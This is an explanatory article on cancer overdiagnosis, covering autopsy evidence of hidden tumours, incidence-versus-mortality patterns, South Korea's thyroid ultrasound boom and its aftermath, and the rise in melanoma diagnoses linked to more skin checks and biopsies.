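# Cancer overdiagnosis as a case of optimizing what can be detected

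## What overdiagnosis is and how it is recognised

Cancer overdiagnosis is the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms or death in the person's lifetime. The diagnosis is correct, in that a pathologist finds cells that meet the accepted criteria for cancer. The best-documented examples are cancers of the thyroid, skin, breast, prostate and kidney. Doctors find such tumours by screening people who feel well, as with mammography, or by chance on a scan ordered for another complaint.

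Welch and Black (2010), in *Overdiagnosis in Cancer*, trace part of the confusion about overdiagnosis to an old dictionary definition of cancer as a growth whose natural course is fatal. That was roughly true when cancers were diagnosed because patients had a lump, bleeding or pain. It doesn't fit well with the small, symptomless growths that modern tests find, some of which grow slowly, stop growing or shrink.

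Overdiagnosis differs from a false positive, which is a test result that suggests disease where further examination finds none. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that nearly half of women in the United States have at least one false positive over ten years of breast screening. These women learn that they don't have cancer, whereas an overdiagnosed patient keeps the diagnosis for life. A misdiagnosis is an error, such as a pathologist mistaking a benign growth for cancer, and a second reader can in principle correct it. In an overdiagnosis, the first reader was right, so there is no error to correct. Overtreatment is treatment that cannot help the patient. It often follows overdiagnosis, but each can occur without the other. A man whose doctors only monitor his harmless prostate cancer is overdiagnosed but not overtreated, while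 a patient dying of cancer may still receive futile chemotherapy.

### Why individual cases stay hidden

Cancers progress at very different rates. Some kill within months, and others cause symptoms and death only after many years. Some grow so slowly that the person dies of something else before the cancer causes symptoms. Others never progress because the tumour outgrows its blood supply, the immune system contains it, or it was never aggressive.

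Overdiagnosis occurs when a lesion does not progress, or when it does but the person dies of another cause before it produces symptoms. Whether the person dies first depends on the tumour's size at detection, its growth rate and the patient's other risks of dying, so even a fast-growing cancer can be an overdiagnosis if a test finds it while it is tiny or in someone with little time left to live. For example, detecting a small tumour might give a useful early warning to a healthy woman of 50 but be an overdiagnosis in a woman of 85 with heart failure.

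To confirm overdiagnosis in a particular person, doctors would have to leave the cancer untreated until that person died of something else, which they rarely do. Once a surgeon removes a lesion, nobody learns what it would have done. A patient who stays well afterwards may owe her health to the operation, or she may never have been in danger. The radiologist William Black, in Dartmouth Medicine's *Hunting too hard*, describes the usual conclusion: "we falsely attribute their good behavior to our treatment".

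Doctors occasionally observe a cancer without treating it. Japan once screened all infants for neuroblastoma, a rare childhood cancer, and diagnoses in children under one rose almost fivefold. Welch and Black report that some oncologists grew uneasy and offered the parents of 17 infants observation instead of treatment. Eleven couples accepted, and in all eleven children the tumour regressed. The doctors had picked small tumours that were doing no obvious damage, so the result is weak evidence about neuroblastoma in general, but it shows that a tumour can meet every criterion for cancer and then go away. Some kidney tumours also grow slowly or shrink. Radiologists measured 53 of them on at least two CT scans before surgery. Twenty-one were growing so slowly that they would need more than two years to double in volume, and seven were shrinking.

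### Lead time and length bias

Cancer diagnoses can rise after a screening programme begins even without overdiagnosis, because screening brings forward diagnoses that would have come anyway. Suppose a mammogram detects a woman's tumour when she is 63, and it would otherwise have produced a lump when she was 67. Her diagnosis comes four years earlier, an interval called the lead time, but the cancer registry still records only one case. If every extra diagnosis were of this kind, an early surplus among screened people would disappear as comparable cancers were diagnosed in unscreened people. Overdiagnosed cancers would never have been diagnosed without screening, so the part of the surplus they account for remains.

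Long follow-up of a randomised trial can distinguish overdiagnosis from earlier diagnosis. In the Mayo Clinic's trial of chest X-rays and sputum tests for lung cancer, six years of screening produced 143 diagnoses in the screened group and 87 in the control group. The control group narrowed the gap by 10 over the next five years but no further in another 16 years of follow-up, leaving 46 more cancers in the screened group. Screening had found 90 of the 143, so Welch and Black put the chance that a screen-detected cancer was an overdiagnosis at about 51%. As a share of all 143 cancers, the excess is 32%. Published estimates of overdiagnosis differ partly because researchers choose different denominators.

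Length bias is the tendency of periodic screening to find slow-growing cancers out of proportion to their number. If a clinic scans everyone in January of even-numbered years, it will miss a tumour that becomes visible in March 2020 and causes symptoms in March 2021. But it will have five chances, from 2022 to 2030, to find a tumour that becomes visible in the same month and would not cause symptoms until March 2030. Screening therefore misses many fast-growing cancers, which are the ones doctors most want to catch early. A tumour that would never cause symptoms is the extreme case, because every scan can detect it until the person dies.

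A Japanese programme of CT screening for lung cancer shows how extensive overdiagnosis can be. Over three years, it found lung cancer in 11.5 of every 1,000 smokers and 10.5 of every 1,000 people who had never smoked, although smokers are at least 15 times as likely to die of the disease. Most of the cancers found in the non-smokers therefore cannot have been the kind that commonly kills.

### The reservoir

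Substantial overdiagnosis requires a large pool of undetected disease in people without symptoms. Epidemiologists call this pool the reservoir, and much of the disease in it would never cause harm. They estimate its size from autopsies of people who died of other causes, and the estimate depends heavily on how finely the pathologist slices the tissue.

The pathologist H. R. Harach and his colleagues examined the thyroid, a gland in the neck, in autopsies of 101 Finnish adults, taking a slice every 2.5 mm. They found papillary carcinoma, the most common thyroid cancer, in 36%. Many of the tumours were narrower than the gap between slices, so the team estimated how many they had missed and concluded that with thin enough slices nearly every gland might contain one. That conclusion is an extrapolation, and pooled data give much lower figures. *Prevalence of differentiated thyroid cancer in autopsy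 studies over six decades* (Furuya-Kanamori, Bell and colleagues, 2016) combined 35 studies covering 12,834 autopsies and found a prevalence of 4.1% where pathologists had examined part of the gland and 11.2% where they had examined all of it. Even 11.2% is about a hundred times the lifetime risk of dying from thyroid cancer or having it spread, which Welch and Black put at 0.1%.

American doctors diagnose small papillary thyroid cancers more than four times as often in women as in men, although the reservoir of undetected cancers appears similar in both sexes. LeClair, Bell and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Gender Inequity in Thyroid Cancer Diagnosis*, pooled whole-gland autopsies of 2,302 people and found unsuspected papillary cancer in 14.0% of women and 10.8% of men, a difference within the range of chance. Death rates from thyroid cancer are also almost the same. Women see doctors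 more, and doctors more readily examine their thyroids.

Fine slicing has a more selective effect in the breast. Thomas, Del Mar and colleagues (2017), in *Prevalence of incidental breast cancer and precursor lesions in autopsy studies*, pooled 13 studies of 2,363 women with no known breast disease. They estimated that 0.85% had invasive cancer and 8.9% had in-situ cancer, meaning abnormal cells still confined to the ducts or lobules where they arose (called ductal carcinoma in situ, or DCIS, when confined to the milk ducts). A further 9.8% had atypical hyperplasia, an abnormal overgrowth that falls short of cancer. Two of the pooled studies show how results differ with the number of tissue sections examined. American pathologists who took an average of 18 sections from each of 519 women found in-situ cancer in 0.4%, while Danish pathologists who took 549 from each of 109 women found it in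 18.3%. The two teams found invasive cancer at nearly identical rates, 1.0% and 0.9%.

Many women have undetected in-situ breast cancer, but few have undetected invasive cancer. X-rays miss much of the in-situ disease, so a more sensitive test would find more of it. The Danish study, *Breast cancer and atypia among young and middle-aged women*, reports that most of the lesions it found were 5 mm across or less, and that X-rays of the removed tissue missed 55% of the in-situ cancers.

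After the thyroid, the prostate has the largest reservoir of undetected cancer relative to what doctors diagnose in life, and this reservoir grows with age. The review *Global Trends of Latent Prostate Cancer in Autopsy Studies* cites a pooled analysis of 29 studies in which the estimated prevalence rises from 5% in men under 30 to 59% in men over 79. The share found also depends on how thoroughly pathologists examine the gland. *Trends in the Hidden Burden of Cancer in an Autopsy-Based Study* (Uozaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) analysed 811,159 routine Japanese autopsies from 1986 to 2023 and found unsuspected prostate cancer in 2.8% of men. In those autopsies, pathologists usually inspected the prostate by eye and took a single section. Studies that slice the whole gland at regular steps find unsuspected cancer in 20% to 40% of men.

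The Japanese data also show that some organs have almost no reservoir of hidden cancer. Among men in their late seventies, hidden lung cancer equalled about one year of diagnoses at the current rate, compared with about 60 years for thyroid cancer among women in their early fifties. Not all of the hidden cancers were harmless, since 7.3% had already spread.

### Reading incidence against mortality

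Autopsies show how much cancer there is to find. To judge whether doctors are finding it, epidemiologists compare incidence (new diagnoses per person per year) with mortality (deaths from the disease per person per year). Welch, Kramer and Black (2019) made this comparison for the United States from 1975 to 2015 in *Epidemiologic Signatures in Cancer*. They point out that a registry can record only the rate at which doctors diagnose disease, although textbooks define incidence as the rate at which it occurs. The rate of diagnosis rises when more people get cancer and also when doctors look harder for it, while mortality depends much less on how hard they look.

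| Incidence | Mortality | American examples | Likeliest explanation | What the two curves leave open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising | Rising | Lung cancer in women before 2000 | More dangerous disease | The cause, and any overdiagnosis on top |
| Falling | Falling | Stomach, cervical and colorectal cancer | Less dangerous disease | Whether prevention, screening or something else did it |
| Stable | Falling | Hodgkin's lymphoma, chronic myeloid leukaemia | Better treatment | Little |
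| Rising | Flat | Thyroid cancer, kidney cancer, melanoma | Overdiagnosis | A true rise that better treatment offsets |
| Rising | Falling | Breast and prostate cancer | Several effects at once | How much each contributes |

When diagnoses and deaths both rise, the new diagnoses include cancers that kill. Lung cancer rates rose and fell about three decades after smoking did, first in men and then in women. For liver cancer in the UK, Oke, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2018) found in *The mapping of cancer incidence and mortality trends in the UK* that deaths had risen by 239%, roughly in step with diagnoses. Parallel trends do not rule out overdiagnosis, however. The Mayo trial found plenty of it in lung cancer, even though national diagnoses and deaths from the disease move together.

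A fall in both incidence and mortality is good news, but it can have different causes. Stomach cancer declined with almost no screening, probably because infection with the bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* became rarer. Cervical cancer declined largely because screening finds precancerous lesions that doctors then remove. Some of those lesions would never have become cancer, so there may still be overdiagnosis of precancerous lesions, which cancer statistics do not include.

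Rising incidence with flat mortality, the pattern most people associate with overdiagnosis, has a serious alternative explanation. The disease may really be becoming more common while better treatment keeps deaths level. *Epidemiological evidences on overdiagnosis of prostate and kidney cancers in Korean* gives this as a reason for caution, and lists changes in smoking and more effective treatment among the factors that could make incidence and mortality diverge for kidney cancer.

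Welch and colleagues reply that treatment would have to improve by just enough each year to cancel the rise. Deaths would fall if it improved faster and climb if it improved more slowly. When treatment does change a disease, the effect is visible in the mortality curve, as it was around 2000, when the drug imatinib sharply cut deaths from chronic myeloid leukaemia. They also argue that changes in the environment take decades to alter cancer rates, so a jump within a few years usually reflects something doctors have started doing.

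Another check is the number of people whose cancer has already spread when doctors first find it. Treatment cannot lower that number, because it has not yet begun. For thyroid cancer, kidney cancer and melanoma, the number stayed roughly stable while total diagnoses multiplied. The check is good but imperfect. Early detection can lower the number, as it did for prostate cancer, and could in principle hide a true rise in cancer. Better scanners raise the number by revealing tiny metastases that older ones missed.

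Autopsies provide independent evidence on the same objection. If thyroid cancer were really becoming several times more common, pathologists should be finding more of it at autopsy. Furuya-Kanamori and colleagues found no increase from 1970 onward once they allowed for how thorough the examinations were, while reported incidence rose three- to fifteenfold. The Japanese evidence is less clear. Uozaki and colleagues found that hidden prostate cancer increased within age groups and hidden thyroid cancer increased slightly, though methods changed little. LeClair and colleagues note a concern that part of the American rise in thyroid cancer is real, because deaths have increased among patients whose disease was advanced at diagnosis. A modest true rise combined with a much larger rise in detection would fit all of these findings.

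The curves are least reliable when no one can identify the extra testing. Oke and colleagues' comparison also flagged uterine cancer, but Britain has no screening programme for it, so a real increase in the disease deserves more weight as an explanation. The curves also don't give a precise count of overdiagnosed cancers. *Estimating the Proportion of Overdiagnosis among Prostate, Breast, and Thyroid Cancers in China* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that published estimates of the overdiagnosed share range from 1.7% to 67% for prostate cancer, 0% to 57% for breast cancer, and 60% to 90% for thyroid cancer. The studies differ in their populations, screening schedules and methods.

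### Proxy and target

A proxy is a quantity that people measure and optimize in place of a target that is harder to measure. In cancer detection, the proxy is the number of cancers diagnosed, which clinics can count within weeks of a scan and programmes can compare every year. The target is longer and better life, which takes decades to observe and cannot be judged from a single patient's record. Mortality is closer to the target, and Welch and colleagues call it the best single measure of progress against cancer, though it leaves out the harm that treatment does to survivors. When a test finds a lethal tumour early enough for treatment to work, the proxy and the target both improve. When it finds a harmless tumour from the reservoir, the count rises by the same amount, but the patient cannot benefit and may be harmed.

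## Thyroid cancer: ultrasound and a large pool of harmless tumours

Small, harmless thyroid tumours are common, and ultrasound can find many of them. Clinics in South Korea offered ultrasound widely from about 2000, and by 2012 the country had the highest incidence of thyroid cancer in the world.

### From a health check to an operation

The national cancer screening programme that the South Korean government launched in 1999 did not include the thyroid. But clinics already owned ultrasound machines, and *Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (Ahn, Kim and Welch, 2014) describes how providers added a thyroid scan for $30 to $50, which patients paid themselves. In an interview for The ASCO Post's *South Korean Study Sparks Warnings About the Hazards of Overscreening*, Welch called the scan "an easy extra service for them to sell" and noted that the biopsies that followed brought in more money.

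Thyroid scans often reveal nodules, lumps in the gland that are mostly benign. To find out whether a nodule is cancer, a doctor draws out some cells with a thin needle and a pathologist examines them. At ten major Korean hospitals, the yearly number of thyroid scans almost doubled between 2001 and 2004, and the number of ultrasound-guided needle biopsies almost quadrupled, according to Park, Oh and colleagues (2016), in *Association between screening and the thyroid cancer "epidemic" in South Korea*. Korea had no specific guideline on which nodules to investigate until 2010. When the pathologist found cancer, it was nearly always papillary carcinoma. About 93% of patients had surgery, according to national insurance records analysed by Kang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer*.

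Ahn, Kim and Welch reported that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnosis in 2011 was 15 times the rate in 1993, while mortality stayed stable. This combination is the usual sign of overdiagnosis.

### How doctors found the extra tumours

National totals do not show how doctors found each tumour, so Park and colleagues used medical records. They chose 24 hospitals from the national cancer registry, stratified by region, and sampled 6,846 patients diagnosed in 1999, 2005 and 2008. They had to exclude 1,050, mostly because hospitals refused to release the files, which left 5,796 patients.

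Incidence in this sample rose from 6.4 per 100,000 people in 1999 to 40.7 in 2008. Tumours under 20 mm accounted for 94.4% of the rise. The median tumour shrank from 18 mm to 8 mm, and the share found by screening grew from 15% to 56%. The rate of screen-detected tumours under 10 mm rose from 0.27 to 15.00 per 100,000. The rate of tumours of 30 mm or more in patients who came in with symptoms was 0.97 per 100,000 in both years. If thyroid cancer itself had become several times more common, these large, symptomatic tumours should have increased too.

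Screening accounted for only 66% of the rise. The records classed another 19% as clinically detected, meaning that doctors found the tumour while investigating symptoms. Park and colleagues suspect that nobody would have found many of these tumours, either, without an ultrasound scan. The median clinically detected tumour in 2008 measured 9 mm, and they argue that patients and doctors could hardly have noticed so many tumours of that size.

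Cancers that had reached nearby lymph nodes or grown through the surface of the gland made up 62% of the increase. Such spread is a bad sign in most cancers, but it made little difference in the Korean thyroid patients, whose five-year survival relative to the general population was 100.1%. The figure is probably above 100% because people who go for check-ups are in better general health. The rate of cancers that had spread to distant organs, which are the dangerous ones, barely changed.

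Comparisons within Korea support the same explanation. *Thyroid Cancer Screening in South Korea Increases Detection of Papillary Cancers* (2016) compared the country's 16 regions and found that those with more thyroid screening had more thyroid cancer (a correlation of 0.77) but not fewer thyroid cancer deaths (a correlation of −0.08). The uncertainty range for the correlation with deaths is wide, from −0.59 to 0.63, so by itself it is weak evidence that screening has no effect on deaths.

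The contrast is clearer between income groups. Kang and colleagues found that 26% of the richest fifth of adults had had thyroid screening in the two years to mid-2014, against 12% of the poorest fifth. In 2012, doctors diagnosed thyroid cancer in 148 of every 100,000 people in the richest fifth and 85 in the poorest. Thyroid cancer mortality was slightly lower among the rich, at 0.7 per 100,000 against 1.0. This difference may not be due to screening, since rich Koreans also had lower death rates from lung cancer and stroke. The researchers included those two diseases as comparisons because overdiagnosis is less likely there, and the rich had fewer diagnoses of both.

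### Harms of surgery

Removing the thyroid is fairly safe, but it can cause permanent damage. Patients who lose the whole gland must take thyroid hormone for life. The four parathyroid glands, which control calcium in the blood, lie against the thyroid. Losing them or their blood supply causes hypoparathyroidism, in which low calcium leads to cramps and tingling and can require lifelong supplements. The nerves to the vocal cords also run close by, and injuring one can leave a patient hoarse.

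Ahn, Kim and Welch examined insurance claims for more than 15,000 Koreans who had thyroid surgery and found hypoparathyroidism in 11% and vocal-cord paralysis in 2%. About two-thirds of Korean patients had the most extensive operation. Welch told The ASCO Post that removing only half the gland brings the risk of hypoparathyroidism close to zero and often means the patient doesn't need hormone tablets.

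Kang and colleagues measured the same two complications nationally, in adults aged 20 and over. They excluded problems that patients sought care for only in the first 30 days, because many of those are temporary.

| Year | New cases | New cases per 100,000 adults | Patients with complications after day 30 | Deaths from thyroid cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2006 | 15,943 | 46.6 | 3,043 | 322 |
| 2008 | 26,474 | 73.7 | 4,450 | 332 |
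| 2010 | 34,981 | 95.4 | 6,946 | 344 |
| 2012 | 44,174 | 115.0 | 6,937 | 358 |
| 2013 | 42,818 | 110.5 | 7,694 | 379 |
| 2014 | 31,923 | 81.7 | 6,610 | 339 |
| 2015 | 25,165 | 63.5 | 4,294 | 331 |

From 2006 to 2015, about 54,800 patients had one of these complications and about 3,500 people died of thyroid cancer. The complication count may be too high, because it includes patients who had only a single clinic visit between one month and one year after surgery, and some of them will have recovered. Some of the operations were also for cancers that needed removing. Even so, if most of the extra diagnoses were overdiagnoses, tens of thousands of Koreans risked these injuries with no prospect of benefit.

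Treatment often continued after surgery. In a later national cohort of 434,228 patients, 44% received radioactive iodine, which destroys remaining thyroid tissue, and 92% took thyroid hormone for more than 90 days. Park and colleagues cite an estimate that the annual cost of thyroid cancer to South Korea rose from $257 million in 2000 to $1.7 billion in 2010.

### The fall after 2012

Incidence among adults then fell by 45% between 2012 and 2015. No plausible change in the causes of cancer works that fast, so the fall is a natural experiment in what happens when doctors search less for tumours. It has no control group, because the whole country changed at roughly the same time, and researchers disagree about what triggered the fall.

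In the best-known account, a public debate led to fewer thyroid cancer operations in South Korea. In 2014, a group of Korean doctors campaigned against routine thyroid screening, and the press covered the campaign. Within a year, thyroid cancer operations had dropped by 35%, a figure that Park and colleagues take from Ahn and Welch's *South Korea's Thyroid-Cancer "Epidemic"* (2015). An expert committee organised by the National Cancer Center later advised against routine thyroid ultrasound for healthy people.

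In *Decreasing trends in thyroid cancer incidence in South Korea* (2021), Oh, Lim and colleagues object that incidence in the national registry peaked in 2012, two years before the debate. They point instead to guidelines. In 2009, the American Thyroid Association advised doctors to investigate only nodules larger than 1 cm in most patients. In 2010, a Korean guideline advised against needle biopsy of nodules under 0.5 cm unless there were other signs of cancer, such as a suspicious lymph node. One large Korean hospital had diagnosed fewer cancers under 0.5 cm since 2009. Nationally, the annual growth in diagnoses slowed from 26% to 11% in women after 2008 and from 26% to 15% in men after 2009.

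Each account probably explains a different part of the curve. In the yearly figures from Kang and colleagues, incidence fell from 115.0 to 110.5 in 2013, then to 81.7 in 2014 and 63.5 in 2015. Less than a tenth of the total fall came before 2014, the year of the debate. The guidelines may explain why growth slowed and then stopped, but the steep part of the decline coincides with the campaign. The differences between income groups also suggest a change in behaviour. Incidence halved in the richest fifth, who had been having the most scans, and fell by 40% in the poorest.

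Oh and colleagues also suggest that a decade of screening had used up part of the pool of harmless tumours. They cite a fall in the number of cancers diagnosed per 100 needle biopsies, from 36.5 in 2004 to 25.1 in 2011, but that could equally mean that doctors had started to biopsy less suspicious nodules. The suggestion also fits poorly with how common these tumours are. At the start of 2023, about 1.1% of Koreans were living with a thyroid cancer diagnosis made since 1999, while autopsy studies taken together find thyroid cancer in 11% of people. Many autopsy tumours are too small to see on a scan, so the pool that ultrasound can detect is smaller than 11%, but it would have to be far smaller for screening to have emptied it.

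### The return

Diagnoses began to rise again in 2016. In *Cancer Statistics in Korea*, a report from the national registry, Park, Jung and colleagues found that incidence fell by 12.2% a year between 2011 and 2016, then rose by 5.6% a year until 2022. There were 33,914 new cases and 404 deaths in 2022. The incidence rate, adjusted to a world standard population, was 48.4 per 100,000 that year, about three-quarters of its 2012 peak of 63.4.

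Thyroid cancer was Korea's most common cancer from 2010 to 2014, lost that position after the debate, and regained it in 2019. It was still first in the 2023 figures, which the government released in January 2026. According to The Financial News' *Korean men are getting this cancer the most* (2026), five-year relative survival for thyroid cancer in that release was 100.2%.

Routine registry statistics do not show how doctors found each tumour, so we cannot use them to check whether clinics have gone back to selling thyroid scans. To find out, someone would have to repeat the record review that Park, Oh and colleagues did for 1999 to 2008. The high survival suggests that most of the new diagnoses are again of tumours that pose little danger. If so, the debate sharply reduced overdiagnosis for a few years but did not remove the conditions that produced it.

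### Did fewer diagnoses cost lives?

If early detection had been preventing deaths, cutting back on it should eventually have raised them. In *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2024) report a rise that seems to fit this prediction. They followed 434,228 patients diagnosed between 2005 and 2018, grouped them by year of diagnosis, and divided each group's deaths from thyroid cancer by the total years its members had lived since diagnosis. The death rate fell from 1.94 per 1,000 person-years for patients diagnosed in 2005 to 0.76 for those diagnosed in 2013, then rose to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018. Kim and colleagues suggest that doctors may now be overlooking high-risk patients.

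The death rate per patient can rise without any extra deaths if doctors stop diagnosing harmless tumours, because the same deaths are spread over fewer patients. Kim and colleagues report that incidence fell from 91.9 per 100,000 in 2012 to 50.6 in 2015. If every missing case was harmless, this fall would multiply the death rate per patient by 1.8, from 0.76 to about 1.4. The reported figure is 2.70, so a further doubling needs another explanation. Falling incidence also cannot explain the rise after 2015, because incidence was stable from then until 2018 while the death rate per patient kept rising.

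A second distortion comes from the length of follow-up, which ended for all patients at the end of 2019. The 2013 patients were followed for six to seven years, but the 2018 patients for only one to two. The most aggressive thyroid cancers often kill within a year, so the death rate is highest in the first year after diagnosis. The 2018 patients would therefore have a higher average death rate over their shorter follow-up, even if they did just as well as the earlier patients.

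In an invented group of 1,000 patients, two die of thyroid cancer in the first year and one more dies every two years after that. The death rate is about 0.7 per 1,000 person-years over six and a half years, but 1.5 over one and a half years. Multiplying the second figure by 1.8 to account for the missing harmless cases gives 2.7. The two distortions together are therefore large enough to produce the whole rise, though the example's numbers were chosen to land near the published ones and don't rule out other causes.

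In one comparison, Kim and colleagues avoided the follow-up problem by counting only deaths within a year of diagnosis. These were more frequent among patients diagnosed in 2015–2018 than among those diagnosed in 2012–2014, and about as frequent as in 2005–2011. But the shrinking denominator affects this comparison too. In registry counts from Oh and colleagues, diagnoses of anaplastic carcinoma, the deadliest type, changed little, from 181 in 2011–2013 to 197 in 2014–2016. All thyroid cancer diagnoses fell from 128,909 to 82,464 between the same periods. The anaplastic share therefore rose from 1.4 to 2.4 per 1,000 patients, mostly because fewer patients were diagnosed with harmless tumours.

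The study's breakdown by type of surgery has a similar weakness. Mortality rose among patients who had the whole thyroid removed and among those who had no surgery, but not among those who had only part removed. By 2018, surgeons were performing the smaller operation in more than half of cases. As they moved low-risk patients into that group, the patients who still had the whole gland removed would have been sicker on average than before. The group without surgery is hard to interpret because it mixes patients too ill for an operation with others whose doctors were monitoring a small tumour.

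Deaths in the whole population do not depend on how many harmless tumours doctors find. If the risk per patient had really risen 3.6-fold while the number of patients fell by almost half, deaths among newly diagnosed patients would have roughly doubled. National deaths from thyroid cancer rose much less, from 339 in 2014 and 331 in 2015 to 404 in 2022, in a population that was growing older. Age-adjusted mortality fell by 4.3% a year from 2003 to 2022, and Park, Jung and colleagues found no change in that trend after the debate.

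Kim and colleagues anticipate this comparison and argue that national mortality could hide a recent change because it mixes patients diagnosed over many years. That is a fair point about slow-growing cancers, but the deaths behind their 2018 figure all happened within two years of diagnosis, so a large excess should have appeared in the national totals by 2022. The number of cancers diagnosed at a distant stage also fell, from 816 in 2011–2013 to 589 in 2014–2016, although the registry lacked a stage for 6% to 7% of cases.

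A small number of dangerous cancers may still have been missed. Kim and colleagues had no data on tumour type or stage. They saw the rise in every age group, most strongly in patients aged 80 or over. Comparing the 2013 and 2018 patients over the same number of years would remove one distortion, and counting deaths per head of population instead of per patient would remove the other.

The long decline in mortality could also mean that screening prevented some deaths. Oh and colleagues note that deaths began falling between 2002 and 2004 and distant-stage cancers in 2010, in the order one would expect if doctors were catching dangerous tumours earlier. However, deaths began falling very soon after ultrasound spread, even though thyroid cancer usually takes many years to kill, and they kept falling after screening declined. Any benefit must have been small in absolute terms, since the age-adjusted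 death rate fell only from 0.4 per 100,000 in 1999 to 0.3 in 2022.

### Overdiagnosis in 63 countries

Thyroid cancer has been overdiagnosed in many countries, and Korea is an extreme case. *Evolving epidemiological patterns of thyroid cancer and estimates of overdiagnosis in 2013–17 in 63 countries worldwide* (Li and colleagues, 2024) estimated that about 1.7 million people in those countries were overdiagnosed with thyroid cancer from 2013 to 2017.

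Their method relies on the ages at which people are diagnosed. Before ultrasound, thyroid cancer became steadily more common with age, as most adult cancers do. Where doctors scan many healthy people, diagnoses cluster in middle age. In Korea, the rate is now highest among people in their thirties and forties. The researchers use the shape of the pre-ultrasound curve to estimate how many diagnoses each country would have without the extra testing, and count those above the estimate as overdiagnosis.

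The method assumes that the true age pattern is much the same everywhere and has not changed over time. If obesity or some environmental exposure had made thyroid cancer more common in middle-aged people, the method would wrongly count those cases as overdiagnosis. Lead time can also distort the total, because a tumour found at 45 that would have caused symptoms at 65 adds to the middle-aged bulge even though it was found early, not overdiagnosed. The total is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as an exact count.

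An earlier analysis from the International Agency for Research on Cancer, the World Health Organization's cancer agency, estimated that about 90% of thyroid cancers diagnosed in Korean women in 2003–2007 were overdiagnosed. ecancer's *Overdiagnosis is a major driver of the thyroid cancer epidemic* reports that the corresponding figures were 70% to 80% in Australia, France, Italy and the United States, and about 50% in Japan.

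*Overdiagnosis of Papillary Thyroid Cancer* estimates from a simulation that between 72% and 94% of papillary thyroid cancers diagnosed in American adults from 1991 to 2019 were overdiagnosed. That agrees fairly well with the agency's figure, but the simulation counts a cancer as overdiagnosed if finding it had no effect on mortality. Some of those cancers might still have grown into a lump that sent the patient to a doctor.

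## Melanoma: more skin checks, more biopsies and a lower bar for diagnosis

Melanoma is a cancer of the cells that give skin its colour. American doctors diagnose it about six times as often as they did in 1975. Thyroid diagnoses rose because ultrasound revealed hidden tumours, but moles are visible without a scan. The number of melanoma diagnoses therefore depends on how many people doctors check, how readily they cut out a mole for testing, and where pathologists draw the line between an unusual mole and a cancer.

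H. Gilbert Welch, the pathologist Benjamin Mazer and the dermatologist Adewole Adamson argued in *The Rapid Rise in Cutaneous Melanoma Diagnoses* (New England Journal of Medicine, 2021) that most of the rise is explained by doctors checking more people, biopsying more moles and calling more of the results melanoma. Many dermatologists disagree.

### Diagnoses and deaths since 1975

The increase is steepest for melanoma in situ, in which the abnormal cells have not grown below the top layer of skin. It is about 50 times as common as in 1975, according to Undark's *Are We Screening Too Much for Skin Cancer?* (2021), and by 2020 Americans received roughly 100,000 diagnoses each of in-situ and invasive melanoma. The review *Advances in melanoma* reports a threefold rise in melanoma in the United States rather than a sixfold one, probably because it leaves out in-situ cases. Invasive diagnoses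 did not fall, according to the Lown Institute's *Is overdiagnosis behind the increase in melanoma cases?*, although they should have if removing in-situ lesions had prevented many invasive cancers.

Deaths rose far less than diagnoses, but the trend in deaths differed between the sexes, although the death rate is usually described as flat. *Estimating Overdiagnosis of Melanoma Using Trends Among Black and White Patients* (Adamson, Suarez and Welch, 2022) found that between 1975 and 2014 melanoma mortality was stable in White women and rose by almost 50% in White men. Some of the extra diagnoses in men therefore probably reflect more disease.

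The melanoma death rate began to fall in about 2013, but this is poor evidence that finding more melanomas saves lives. The pathologist David Elder, in *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era—And Beyond* (2024), attributes the fall to new drugs for advanced melanoma. The timing supports him, because dermatologists had been promoting skin checks since the 1980s without any such fall. Until recently, half of patients whose melanoma had spread to other organs died within 8 to 12 months, but many now live for several years.

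### More checks and more biopsies

The American Academy of Dermatology has run free skin checks since 1985. Bruce Thiers, then its president, told Undark for a 2021 article that dermatologists had done more than 2.8 million of them and had found over 278,000 suspicious lesions and 31,500 suspected melanomas. *Are primary care physicians overdiagnosing cutaneous melanoma?* (Lin, 2021) cites a 2011 survey in which more than half of family physicians and general internists said they also did full-body examinations to screen for skin cancer.

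These figures show that skin checks are common, but not how fast they have increased. Biopsies are easier to count because doctors bill for each one. MDedge's *Does screening for skin cancer result in melanoma overdiagnosis?* reports that skin biopsies became more common among people on Medicare, the public insurance for older Americans, with the share who had one rising from 5% in 2004 to 8% in 2017. Melanoma diagnoses in people aged 65 and over doubled during the same period, according to ecancer.

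Welch, Woloshin and Schwartz (2005), in *Skin biopsy rates and incidence of melanoma*, measured the link between biopsy rates and melanoma diagnoses in nine parts of the United States. Among people aged 65 and over, biopsies rose from 2,847 per 100,000 in 1986 to 7,222 in 2001, and melanoma diagnoses rose from 45 to 108. Assuming the true amount of disease in each area stayed the same, every 1,000 extra biopsies led to 12.6 extra melanoma diagnoses. The figure dropped to 6.9 when the researchers allowed for a steady rise in the disease, estimated separately for each area. The extra cases were all in-situ or localised cancers, and advanced melanoma did not increase with the biopsy rate.

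Applying the two figures to the 4,375 additional biopsies per 100,000 people accounts for 55 and 30 of the 63 additional melanomas, so more biopsies would explain roughly half to nearly nine-tenths of the rise. The study cannot prove that more biopsies caused the rise, since a real increase in suspicious moles would also lead doctors to do more biopsies. But a real increase should also have produced more advanced cancers, and their rate stayed relatively stable.

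The share of skin biopsies that turned out to be melanoma hardly changed, from one in 63 in 1986 to one in 67 in 2001. If doctors had only begun to biopsy moles that looked less suspicious, that share should have fallen. This suggests that either there was much more melanoma to find or pathologists were diagnosing it more readily. It is only weak evidence, because the biopsy count includes samples taken for other skin conditions.

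Biopsies per person can rise because doctors examine people more often or because they biopsy more readily at each examination, and insurance claims do not separate the two. The evidence that doctors biopsy more readily is mostly testimony. The pathologist Earl Glusac told National Geographic that dermatologists once tested only moles the size of a dime or larger and now test growths one-fifth that size. Many doctors also use a dermatoscope, a lighted magnifier that reveals more melanomas than the naked eye. Welch, Mazer and Adamson suggest leaving alone any pigmented spot narrower than a pencil eraser, about 6 mm.

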